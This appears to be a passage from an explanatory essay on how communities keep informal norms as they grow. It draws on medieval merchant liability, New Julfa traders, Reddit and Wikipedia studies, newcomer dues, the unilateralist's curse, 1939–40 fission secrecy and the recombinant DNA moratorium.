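In the honesty condition, p had fallen because fewer defaults were traced to the right person. Leaving town had also become a better option for defaulters. Moving between towns had once been costly. In Venice, for example, a newcomer had to pay taxes for at least ten years to become a citizen. But Florence's later treaties show that defaulters were leaving home to avoid their fines. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least twelve agreements with other Italian cities that let each city arrest the other's runaways.

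English merchants could instead register a debt with the royal chancery, which was expensive but gave them a claim on the borrower's property. Greif found one registered debt in 1257 and 43 in 1271, and suggests that the old system may have been failing. But the numbers are small, and merchants might have registered more debts because they were lending more or had come to trust the king's courts.

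Diversity also mattered, mainly through differences in wealth and occupation among a town's own citizens. Suppose every merchant gains 10 a year from the system and has a 5 per cent annual chance of losing whatever goods he has in another town. A small merchant with goods worth 40 abroad loses 2 a year on average and comes out 8 ahead, while a rich one with goods worth 1,000 loses 50 on average and ends up 40 worse off. In practice the rich merchant gains less than 10, because he is well known abroad and can borrow on his own reputation. Residents who don't trade gain nothing directly, but still suffer when foreign merchants stay away during a dispute.

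The places that left first fit this explanation. London, by far the largest English town, won exemption for its merchants in the 1130s but kept the right to seize other people's goods. Ypres, the largest city in Flanders, obtained a similar assurance from the English king about a century later. In Florence, rich merchants took political control in the second half of the thirteenth century and then negotiated a series of treaties against the system. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of northern and central Italy agreed to abolish it. The rich still wanted collective retaliation against robbery and unfair taxes, which threatened their own goods abroad, and Italian cities went on using it for those purposes for centuries.

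The decline of collective liability for debt is the best historical evidence that growth can undermine informal enforcement, though the system was only partly informal, since it relied on courts that could seize property. The decline began in several regions at about the same time without a common war or upheaval, which makes an outside cause less likely. It was also slower than the treaties and statutes suggest. England abolished collective liability in 1275, but 42 per cent of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters from 1324 to 1333 still mention it, as do 35 per cent of those from 1360 to 1370. By the 1360s, more of the cases involved foreign towns, which were outside the English king's jurisdiction.

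### The Armenians of New Julfa

In the early seventeenth century, Shah Abbas I of Iran deported the Armenians of Julfa, a trading town on the Aras river, and settled them in New Julfa, a suburb of his capital, Isfahan. From there they sold Iranian silk and other goods through a network that stretched from Amsterdam and Venice to India and Manila. The historian Sebouh Aslanian reconstructed this network in *From the Indian Ocean to the Mediterranean* (2011), partly from letters that the British navy seized aboard a ship in 1748.

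Wealthy merchants in New Julfa provided the capital, and agents travelled with it for years in return for a share of the profit. The agents were almost always fellow Julfans, and their families usually stayed at home. Merchants filled their letters with prices, political news and reports on how other people's agents were behaving. An agent who gambled away his master's silk in India could expect people in New Julfa to hear about it and his relatives to suffer.

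The Julfans also had an assembly of merchants that heard disputes and could certify documents for use abroad. Aslanian therefore thinks gossip and a semi-official tribunal worked together. This arrangement resembles that of the diamond bourses and falls between the two descriptions of the Maghribis.

Political violence ruined the New Julfa merchants' network. Afghan invaders took Isfahan in 1722 and extorted an enormous sum from New Julfa. In the 1740s Nadir Shah taxed its merchants ruthlessly and had some of them killed, and many of the survivors fled to India, Russia or Italy. The network had not taken in large numbers of strangers before this, and its members were still few enough to know one another.

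The network's closed structure made the violence more damaging. Capital, recruits, news and judgments came from one suburb, so the distant settlements could not easily carry on without it. Aslanian contrasts the Julfans with Sephardic Jewish merchants, who paid outsiders a commission to act for them and so could expand beyond their own community. The Julfans needed to trust strangers less, but they had fewer people to turn to when their home town collapsed.

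Violence can also weaken honesty among people who survive it. A merchant who expects a ruler to ruin him has little future trade to protect, so he has less reason to be honest, much like an entrant who may soon move away. An observer who saw only the cheating might wrongly blame it on a decline in communal feeling.

### Did courts replace these systems or weaken them?

A community may also stop enforcing its norms because something else, such as courts, now enforces them. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, studied this with a version of Dixit's circle of traders in which people keep meeting new partners and may refuse to trade. They found that courts weaken community punishment, but that the two together support honest trade over a wider range than courts could alone.

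Without courts, traders who hear that a man has cheated refuse to deal with him. Once a court can make him keep his word, some will trade with him anyway. He then loses less trade by having a bad reputation, so he has less reason to be honest in dealings that the court can't reach. In the base case, suppose the court's protection persuades a third of a known cheat's former partners to take him back. He now loses two-thirds of his trade instead of all of it, and his expected loss falls from 7.2 to 4.8, less than the 5 he gains by cheating. Cheating has become profitable even though traders are as willing to gossip as before and the group is no larger or more diverse.

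Masten and Prüfer apply their model to the law merchant, a body of commercial custom that private judges are supposed to have administered across medieval Europe. They suggest that its rise and decline had more to do with better ships than with governments being weak at first and strong later, which was the explanation earlier writers gave. As ships made long voyages cheaper and safer, the mix of trade changed in ways that favoured community enforcement at first and state courts later. Their model shows that this could have happened, but the changes in shipping and government overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

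Greif doubts that the law merchant kept strangers honest. In a model by Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), a court at a fair records who has cheated, and merchants check the record before each deal. Greif objects that medieval courts had no reliable way to identify people, and that a cheat could send an agent in his place. If he is right, state courts mainly replaced the towns' system of collective liability, and any theory of the transition has to explain why that system declined.

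The English debt register is consistent with either explanation. Greif interprets the rise from one entry to 43 as a sign that collective liability was failing. Masten and Prüfer's reasoning suggests that the king's courts could have helped cause the failure, since a lender with a claim on the borrower's property cares less about the borrower's reputation. The surviving figures are too sparse to show whether merchants began registering debts before or after disputes over membership became common, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

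Even where the state took over, the change was difficult. In 1283, eight years after England abolished collective liability for debt, the Crown acknowledged in the Statute of Acton Burnell that merchants had grown poor because they had no quick way to recover their loans. Parliament and the Crown spent decades improving the new procedures. In France, the king put royal officials in charge of justice at the Champagne fairs, decided in 1326 that this had reduced trade, and brought the old system back.

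Germany had no central ruler strong enough to provide an alternative to community enforcement. Creditors hired feudal lords with private armies to make a debtor's town pay, and Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433. But Masten and Prüfer note that community enforcement persisted in China and India over the same period, even though their governments were comparatively strong and unified.

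In Italy the outcome depended on how rich a merchant was. Wealthy families built large firms with branches and property abroad, which foreign lenders could seize if the firm didn't pay. Small merchants had no such property, so strangers had little reason to lend to them without a guarantee from their town.

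## How have some communities grown without losing their norms?

A medieval lender could deal with a stranger because the stranger's town vouched for him. Later communities have taken in strangers in other ways, such as making newcomers prove themselves or splitting into smaller units. The best measurements of how well these methods work come from websites, because they record almost everything members write and most punishments.

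Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups older than the web, is the standard example of a community that failed to keep its norms as it grew. Every September, new university students got access and annoyed the regulars by ignoring their customs, until the students learned the customs or left. Then the internet provider America Online gave all its customers access. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) dates this to September 1993, while *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) dates it to 1994. Newcomers now arrived all year, faster than the regulars could teach them, and nobody could turn them away because no single body ran Usenet. Users called this the Eternal September.

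Much of this story comes from the memories of early members. Boing Boing (2015) shared a piece by Jason Koebler in which a former user remembered an enlightened world of serious discussion, but attributed most of that memory to "heavy rose-tinting" and to having been young, arrogant and part of a clique.

### Reddit forums after a sudden surge

Reddit is a website of many separate forums, each with its own rules and moderators. In one forum, NoSleep, people post horror stories and readers have to treat every story as true. Commenters may not ask whether a story really happened, or even tell the author that it was a nice story. In May 2014, when NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers, Reddit started subscribing every new user to it automatically. Its subscriber count doubled in less than a month and reached 7.8 million by October 2016.

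The members whom Kiene and colleagues interviewed thought the forum had grown without getting much worse. About a dozen moderators removed comments that broke the rules, and used a private forum to agree on how to apply the rules. Ordinary members voted bad comments down until Reddit hid them. Software flagged obvious breaches, and the comment box displayed a reminder of the rules. Nobody could post more than one story a day, which limited the damage a newcomer could do before learning the rules.

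Voting avoids two of the problems that growth usually causes. First, punishing someone normally takes effort that people would rather leave to others, but a vote takes one click. Second, a fixed number of checks becomes too few as a group grows, but on NoSleep every newcomer who learned the rule could also enforce it.

The forum stayed orderly, but its writers lost some freedom. After the surge, moderators banned stories about demons and vampires, which annoyed experienced writers who thought they could make such stories believable. One writer said he now contributed less often. Kiene and colleagues interviewed only 12 people, and just one described himself as a former member, so they may have missed many people who left because of the changes.

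Lin and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with 45.7 million comments from NoSleep and nine other forums that Reddit had promoted in the same way. The average comment's score, meaning votes for it minus votes against, dropped by about 0.35 points around the time of the promotion, but over the following year it was 0.3 points higher than before. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the forums' topics did not drift towards those of Reddit as a whole. In months when moderators deleted more than about a tenth of a forum's comments, scores were 0.6 points higher. Most of the forums were lightly moderated, though, so forums could evidently survive without NoSleep's strictness.

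This is good evidence that sudden growth needn't ruin a community, but weaker evidence that the original members were happy. Newcomers could have outvoted them and approved of comments they disliked, and Lin and colleagues did not separate the two groups. Scores also rose in a similar forum that Reddit had not promoted, so growth probably doesn't explain the later improvement. Reddit chose which forums to promote and may have avoided badly run ones.

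Subscriber numbers also exaggerate how many people the forums had to absorb. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting on NoSleep each month grew by only 8 per cent in a year, while in a forum about data visualisation it tripled. Lin and colleagues suggest that growth slows as departures catch up with arrivals. If 1,000 people join a forum every month and a tenth of its active members leave, it will settle at 10,000 members, when 1,000 also leave each month. There will then be nine established members to teach each newcomer. A forum ten times the size with the same turnover would have the same ratio, so the regulars' burden depends on the rate of arrival relative to the forum's size. This is also why Usenet could cope with the newcomers who arrived each September.

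### How Wikipedia drove newcomers away

Wikipedia kept up its standards as it grew, but lost many of the people it needed. The number of active editors rose from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues blame the decline on how the site responded to its popularity (*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2012).

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or undo someone else's edit. When vandalism increased, volunteers wrote programs to deal with it. One, ClueBot NG, undoes more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Another, Huggle, shows a human editor one suspicious change after another and lets them reject each with a single click.

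Halfaker and colleagues tested whether editors were rejecting more newcomers because the newcomers had got worse. They took 100 newcomers from each half-year and had people judge their first edits without seeing the dates. The share who meant well fell from 92 per cent in early 2005 to 80 per cent in early 2006, then stayed roughly constant. But over the next year, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the share of them still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

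Those first rejections can account for only a small part of the loss. They affected an extra 12 per cent of well-meaning newcomers, about a quarter of whom would otherwise have stayed. Even if all of them had left, the share who stayed would have fallen by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Other editors also deleted newcomers' articles and sent them automated warnings, and the rules had become much longer. Later newcomers may also have been less committed.

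The tools probably did some harm by ending conversations. By custom, Wikipedia editors whose changes are undone can ask about it on the article's discussion page. In 2010, editors who had rejected a newcomer's change by hand replied 56 per cent of the time, while Huggle users replied only 7 per cent. Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most rejected newcomers had misunderstood the site's norms, which a reply could have explained.

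Newcomers also had little chance of changing those norms. Editors accepted 27 of the 217 policies proposed in 2005, and 24 of the 348 proposed in 2006. After that they accepted about 7.5 per cent of a shrinking number of proposals. Newer editors who tried to amend an existing policy were also more likely than long-standing ones to have their changes undone. The rules that early members had written for a fast-growing site were still in force when it was short of editors.

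Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes a study that found the same pattern as Wikipedia's in 769 other large wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit. On average, these wikis grew, levelled off and shrank, while rejecting more newcomers and keeping fewer. They did so in different years, so the rise of Facebook or smartphones is an unlikely cause. Few of them used automated tools, which suggests that a community can drive newcomers away without such tools.

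### Restricting entry

Many sites try to keep vandals out by making contributors open an account first. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) compared 136 wikis in the weeks just before and just after they suddenly introduced this requirement. In a typical wiki, edits that other members later undid fell from 44 a week to 10. Edits that lasted fell from 617 to 409, so the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it prevented.

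Members who already had accounts also made about 37 per cent fewer lasting edits, even though the new requirement didn't affect them directly. Hill and Shaw think that contributions from casual visitors, even poor ones, prompt regular members to do more. These wikis chose to require accounts, so others might respond differently, and the study covered too few weeks to show how a community's culture changes over several years.

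The people who run a site can easily overlook this loss. In *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025), Hill describes a fan site manager who was proud of the site's new restrictions. They had prevented more than 70 per cent of bad content, but Hill's team found that they had also reduced good content by 20 to 40 per cent, which nobody at the site had noticed. The missing contributors can be especially useful. Champion and Hill (2025) found in *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* that experienced Wikipedia contributors, including some without accounts, tend to work on popular articles that others have neglected.

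Hill used to oppose almost any limit on contributions and now thinks sites have to choose their trade-offs carefully. Strict entry rules protect what a community has already built but keep out potential members. Looser rules bring in more contributions and ideas, but established members then spend more time correcting mistakes and may find that newcomers want a different kind of site.

Sponsorship is a more selective way to restrict entry. An existing member vouches for a newcomer and shares the blame if the newcomer cheats. Suppose a sponsor gains 1 by bringing in a new partner, but would lose all his own future trade, worth 9 in the base case, if the partner cheated. He will vouch only for people he thinks have less than a one-in-nine chance of cheating. The group benefits from what he knows about them, but honest people who don't know any members can't get in, and members will tend to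 resemble the founders.

### Making newcomers pay their dues

Groups that let anyone join under any name can't really expel people. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS. After a similar hoax, a group of about 400 parents of premature babies began checking that new members really were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

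In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers meet at random and can see everything a partner has done under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Two honest partners earn 1 each, while someone who cheats an honest partner earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues", which means dealing honestly with established members who are allowed to cheat them. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again.

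Charging newcomers dues wastes less than starting every new partnership with several unprofitable periods, because the established member gains some of what the newcomer loses. If a tenth of the members leave each period and are replaced by newcomers, people earn about 95 per cent of what they would if everyone were always honest. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. For example, a large group that trusted newcomers until somebody cheated would still end up charging dues most of the time, because somebody slips up almost every period.

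In practice, newcomers accept many kinds of disadvantage until they have a reputation. People who traded Magic game cards online expected anyone without a reputation to mail their cards first. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices.

Dues have to be higher where cheating is more profitable. In the base case, a cheat gains 5 and the group catches him four times in five. If he can return under a new name in the next period, dues must be about 7 to deter him. Membership is worth 10 in total to an honest person as patient as the incumbents, so joining is still worthwhile. But the entrant with the short horizon (a δ of 0.8) will stay away even if she is honest, because membership is worth only 5 to her.

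A cash entry fee works in a similar way but is hard to set when some people are much richer than others. Suppose cheating gains a member 1, and a rich member cares only a hundredth as much about money as a poor one. The fee has to be at least 100 to stop the rich member from cheating and rejoining. A poor member who expects to stay for ten periods would gain at most 10 from joining, so a fee high enough to deter the rich member would keep the poor one from joining.

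Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single name per community for life. An organisation would check each applicant's identity and certify the name without seeing it, like someone signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members would stay anonymous but couldn't escape their records, so nobody would need to mistreat newcomers. But everyone would have to trust the organisation never to give anyone a second name.

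The records also have to be accurate. eBay users apparently hesitated to leave bad reviews in case the other side left one in return. One buyer who had a problem with an order received a cheque for more than he had paid, along with a request not to post a negative comment.

Sometimes the effort required to contribute screens out uncommitted newcomers without anyone planning it. Volunteers on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, once had to join a mailing list, learn the project's customs and format their changes correctly. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), this effort filtered out people who weren't really engaged, although it also excluded others. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, has since made contributing much easier.

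AI tools have now removed most of the remaining effort of producing a plausible change, but the volunteers who run a project still have to review it. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou cites one engineer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated proposals is legitimate. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects refuse all outside proposals or accept them only from existing collaborators. Most projects had not yet decided what to do, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. Any sign of good faith that relies on effort, including the local customs that Leeson's traders learned, stops working once people can imitate it easily.

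### Small units with links between them

A large group can also divide its monitoring among smaller ones. Dixit worked out when this pays, using another circle of traders. Watching a trade costs more the further away it is, because a distant monitor knows less about the people involved. If a single monitor watches a circle of circumference C, the total cost is

φDC² / 4

where D is the number of trades per unit of distance and φ (phi) is the cost of watching one trade from one unit away. Doubling the size of the circle therefore quadruples the cost.

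Now split the circle into M equal markets. A local monitor watches each one and exchanges news of cheats with a central office, at a cost of ψC (ψ is psi). Traders can still deal with anyone. More markets mean shorter distances but more messages, and the cheapest number is

M = ½ √(φDC / ψ)

This brings the total cost down to C√(φψDC), which is less than the cost of a single monitor whenever φDC is more than 16ψ. Suppose φ, ψ and D are all 1. When C is 64, a single monitor costs 1,024, while four local ones cost 512. When C is 256, a single monitor costs 16,384, while eight local ones cost 4,096. The cost per trade still doubles with local monitors, from 8 to 16, but it quadruples with a single monitor.

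The model assumes that messages continue to take little effort because there is little cheating to report. That was true of the New York diamond club, whose arbitrators gave only 30 to 40 judgments a year. If cheating became common, the reports would be longer and take more effort when traders needed them most.

Dixit took the importance of local knowledge partly from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined groups that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation water for a long time. The larger groups often had nested bodies, in which small groups of users watched one another and wider bodies handled what concerned several groups. They also tended to use graduated sanctions, punishing a first offence lightly and later ones more severely. A light first punishment protects newcomers who break a rule by mistake and might give up on honesty if the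 group expelled them. But graduated sanctions work only if people keep the same names, because a cheat who can take a new name after each offence will be punished as a first offender every time.

Local monitors may favour their own side. Dealers in New York and Israel suspected each other's panels of this, and Dixit suggests letting a foreign observer sit in on hearings. Monitors can also take over the community they are supposed to protect. A group of far-right nationalists gained control of the Croatian Wikipedia, one of more than 300 language editions. They held all the administrative positions and banned people who disagreed with them. Hill told Joseph that the wider Wikipedia community took ten years to fix the problem.

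Monitors may be more trustworthy if each handles a lot of business. *Professionals of trust*, by Lie-Panis, André and Miton, models a market where buyers can purchase directly from suppliers or go through an intermediary who checks the goods. If there are a quarter as many intermediaries as suppliers, each intermediary handles four times as many sales as a supplier and loses four times as much from a bad reputation. In the paper's example, intermediaries would stay reliable even if they were four times as impatient as suppliers. They take a quarter of the price as commission, which leaves suppliers worse off wherever buyers already trusted the suppliers.

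This depends on buyers noticing bad goods and going elsewhere. Readers of the Croatian Wikipedia may not have known what its administrators had removed, and they had no other Croatian edition to switch to.

### When entrants can go around the gate

Admission rules, sponsors, fees and dues all need a gatekeeper who controls something that entrants want and can't easily get elsewhere. The diamond bourses had this power while dealers depended on them to find buyers. Gossip and voting need no gatekeeper, but they have little effect on people who don't care what the group thinks and can manage without the group.

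No group can charge dues higher than what people gain by joining instead of staying out. In the base case, the dues of 7 that deter cheats are acceptable only to people who could earn less than about 0.3 per period elsewhere. If a rival group offers more, patient and honest entrants will go there instead. The group can lower its dues to attract them, but then cheating and rejoining becomes profitable.

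A community can lose people to a rival without weakening its norms. A writer who dislikes NoSleep's rules can start another horror forum, and the comments there won't appear on NoSleep. A programmer whose changes an open-source project rejects can copy the code and develop it separately. The original communities end up smaller than they might have been, but their remaining members can keep following the same rules.

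Wikipedia's position is more awkward because outsiders can use its articles without joining. Search engines now show AI-written answers above its pages, and companies build the AI systems partly from its text. Hill says that Wikipedia's readership has begun to fall for the first time. Administrators' power to ban vandals doesn't let them bring readers to the site, and volunteers may see less point in writing for a smaller audience.

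Controlling membership is least effective when outsiders can damage what the members are trying to protect. A fishing cooperative can expel someone who catches too much, but he may still be able to fish the same water. If so, he no longer has to follow the cooperative's limits, and he still benefits from everyone else's restraint.

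## When can a single outsider undo a norm that everyone else keeps?

An outsider who fishes the cooperative's water takes some of the fish, but the members' restraint still leaves more than there would be without it. By contrast, if twenty people keep a secret and one tells a newspaper, the silence of the twenty no longer keeps the information from the public.

A *weakest-link norm* stops benefiting anyone once a single capable party breaks it. The clearest example is keeping a dangerous discovery secret. Scientists could boycott a colleague who published the secret, and that might deter others, but readers would still know it. By contrast, a diamond dealer who breaks the norm of honest trade by running off with a parcel harms one seller, and the others can protect themselves by refusing to deal with him.

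The person who breaks such a norm doesn't have to belong to the group that keeps it. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

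### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose N parties could break a weakest-link norm, and each does so with probability r, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − r)^N

If each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one will break it is 23 per cent with 5 parties and 64 per cent with 20. To lower the risk for 20 parties to 23 per cent, each party's chance of breaking the norm would have to fall to about 1.3 per cent.

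The formula assumes that the parties decide independently. If they all rely on the same evidence and advisers, they will tend to break the norm together or not at all, and in the extreme case 20 parties are no riskier than one. But a breach becomes more likely if people expect one. Suppose a scientist would gain 1 by publishing a discovery first, and values keeping it secret at 2. If five others could publish it, there is a 77 per cent chance that none of them will, so her silence is worth about 1.55 and she keeps quiet. If fourteen others could, the chance falls to 49 per cent and her silence is worth about 0.98, so she publishes. The others can reason the same way, which would raise r above 0.05.

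### The unilateralist's curse

People can break a norm without being selfish. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several people each want to do something only if it would benefit everyone. Each honestly estimates its value, and some estimates are too high. If each acts on his own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for all of them.

In the main example, a harmful project has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with 20. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few "could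 do little harm", and they became the country's most hated pest.

In the model, everyone cares only about the common good, the project is worth the same whoever carries it out, and people's errors are independent and unbiased. Real people often gain something by going ahead, such as fame, which makes the problem worse, but they also learn from the same sources and make the same mistakes, which makes it milder.

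Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool what they know before deciding, although this can spread the information they are trying to contain. They can also allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what they would believe if everyone else had judged the project less favourably. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if his estimate of the project's value is above 1, instead of above 0. The chance that somebody carries out the harmful project then falls from about 50 to 9 per cent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. But to set the right threshold, people have to know roughly how many others could act.

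The simplest remedy is for each person to keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing rules or holding a vote. A majority of five people would wrongly approve the harmful project about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if any one of them could go ahead alone. Like the other remedies, this fails if the most optimistic person decides to go ahead anyway.

History seems to count against so much deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that the principle's proponents themselves admit the historical record does not clearly support them. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and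 that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere. When an act is harmless or easy to reverse, a group gains from having many people who might try it. The case for deference is strongest when a mistake would be serious and permanent.

### Fission secrecy, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such finding from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi thought a chain reaction only a remote possibility,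 by which he meant 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi said that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He said only that he would cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

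The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference, but Joliot had no vote. When the French paper appeared, Fermi saw no point in waiting any longer. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, the figure that mattered most. He argued that if the Americans held out, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs.

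At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled a fuller plan to Paris and Britain. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a group in Washington. Joliot's team called the plan reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work was harmless, since it concerned a different and much rarer kind of neutron, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

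The French had several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They feared that someone else would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact. In a letter of 19 April, preserved in his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle but wrote that a pact would have to cover every laboratory capable of working on the question. His objection was reasonable, because the organisers had no way of knowing how many others had noticed the extra neutrons and kept quiet. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had noticed them and at first resolved to tell nobody.

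On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Columbia had also given up on secrecy, partly because of a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told the man and sworn him to secrecy. A false report of a breach can therefore damage a weakest-link norm as much as a real breach.

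A bomb depended on several discoveries, so physicists could still keep the later ones secret. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but his department head persuaded him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

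Asking people one by one to withhold their results did not reach everyone. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Around that time Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was persuading journal editors to send him any papers they were unsure about printing. A committee of physicists then decided which to hold back. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The scheme owed much to Szilard, but in Weart's 1975 interview, *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled leaving him off the list of advisers because some people were prejudiced against him.

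Within weeks the committee had stopped American journals from printing sensitive work on fission. In the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary and praises scientists for their complete cooperation. The papers on the discovery of plutonium finally appeared in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

Breit's scheme had clear advantages over Szilard's. Authors didn't have to recognise the danger themselves and would still get credit for being first. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through one editor, John Tate of *Physical Review*. Suppose each of 20 authors has a 5 per cent chance of submitting a dangerous paper, and editors stop nine in ten of those papers. The chance that at least one is published falls from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent.

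The war helped as well. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. British, French and German scientists had already stopped publishing on fission when war broke out. Most American physicists then moved into war work, where the government's formal secrecy soon replaced self-censorship, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes. So the scheme shows that voluntary control through journals can work for a year or two in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence about peacetime.

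### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the resulting DNA might get into bacteria that live in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

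Andrew Lewis, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also tried to enforce caution alone. He would not share some potentially hazardous hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted them for his own laboratory and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples a month later (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The NIH eventually adopted the precautions Lewis had wanted.

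In July 1974 Berg, Watson and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had worked out how to put combined DNA into bacteria, also signed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

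Scientists had to give up less under the moratorium than Szilard had asked them to. It lasted only seven months, covered only some experiments, and came with the promise of a conference to decide what would happen next. Nobody had to withhold a finished discovery that a rival might be about to publish.

That conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Berg chose the guests, about 150 molecular biologists. About 60 of them came from other countries, including the Soviet Union. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that the profession could not regulate itself wisely and that the public should take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

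The guests disagreed as well. Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a statement allowing most work to resume under safeguards. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

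The losing side could not simply ignore the vote, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke its rules. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and stricter guidelines followed in 1976. The riskiest experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress debated several bills, but none became law.

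Asilomar was less of a success for informal enforcement than it may seem, because a government funder backed the rules almost from the start. The moratorium itself held without that backing, but the dangers turned out to be minimal, so nobody knows how much harm a single breach would have done.

### The gene-edited babies

The debate over editing human embryos began in much the same way. *Trust in Science* (2017) notes that in both cases scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on some uses of the technology, and then held a larger conference. But this time somebody went ahead with a use that the scientists had wanted to ban.

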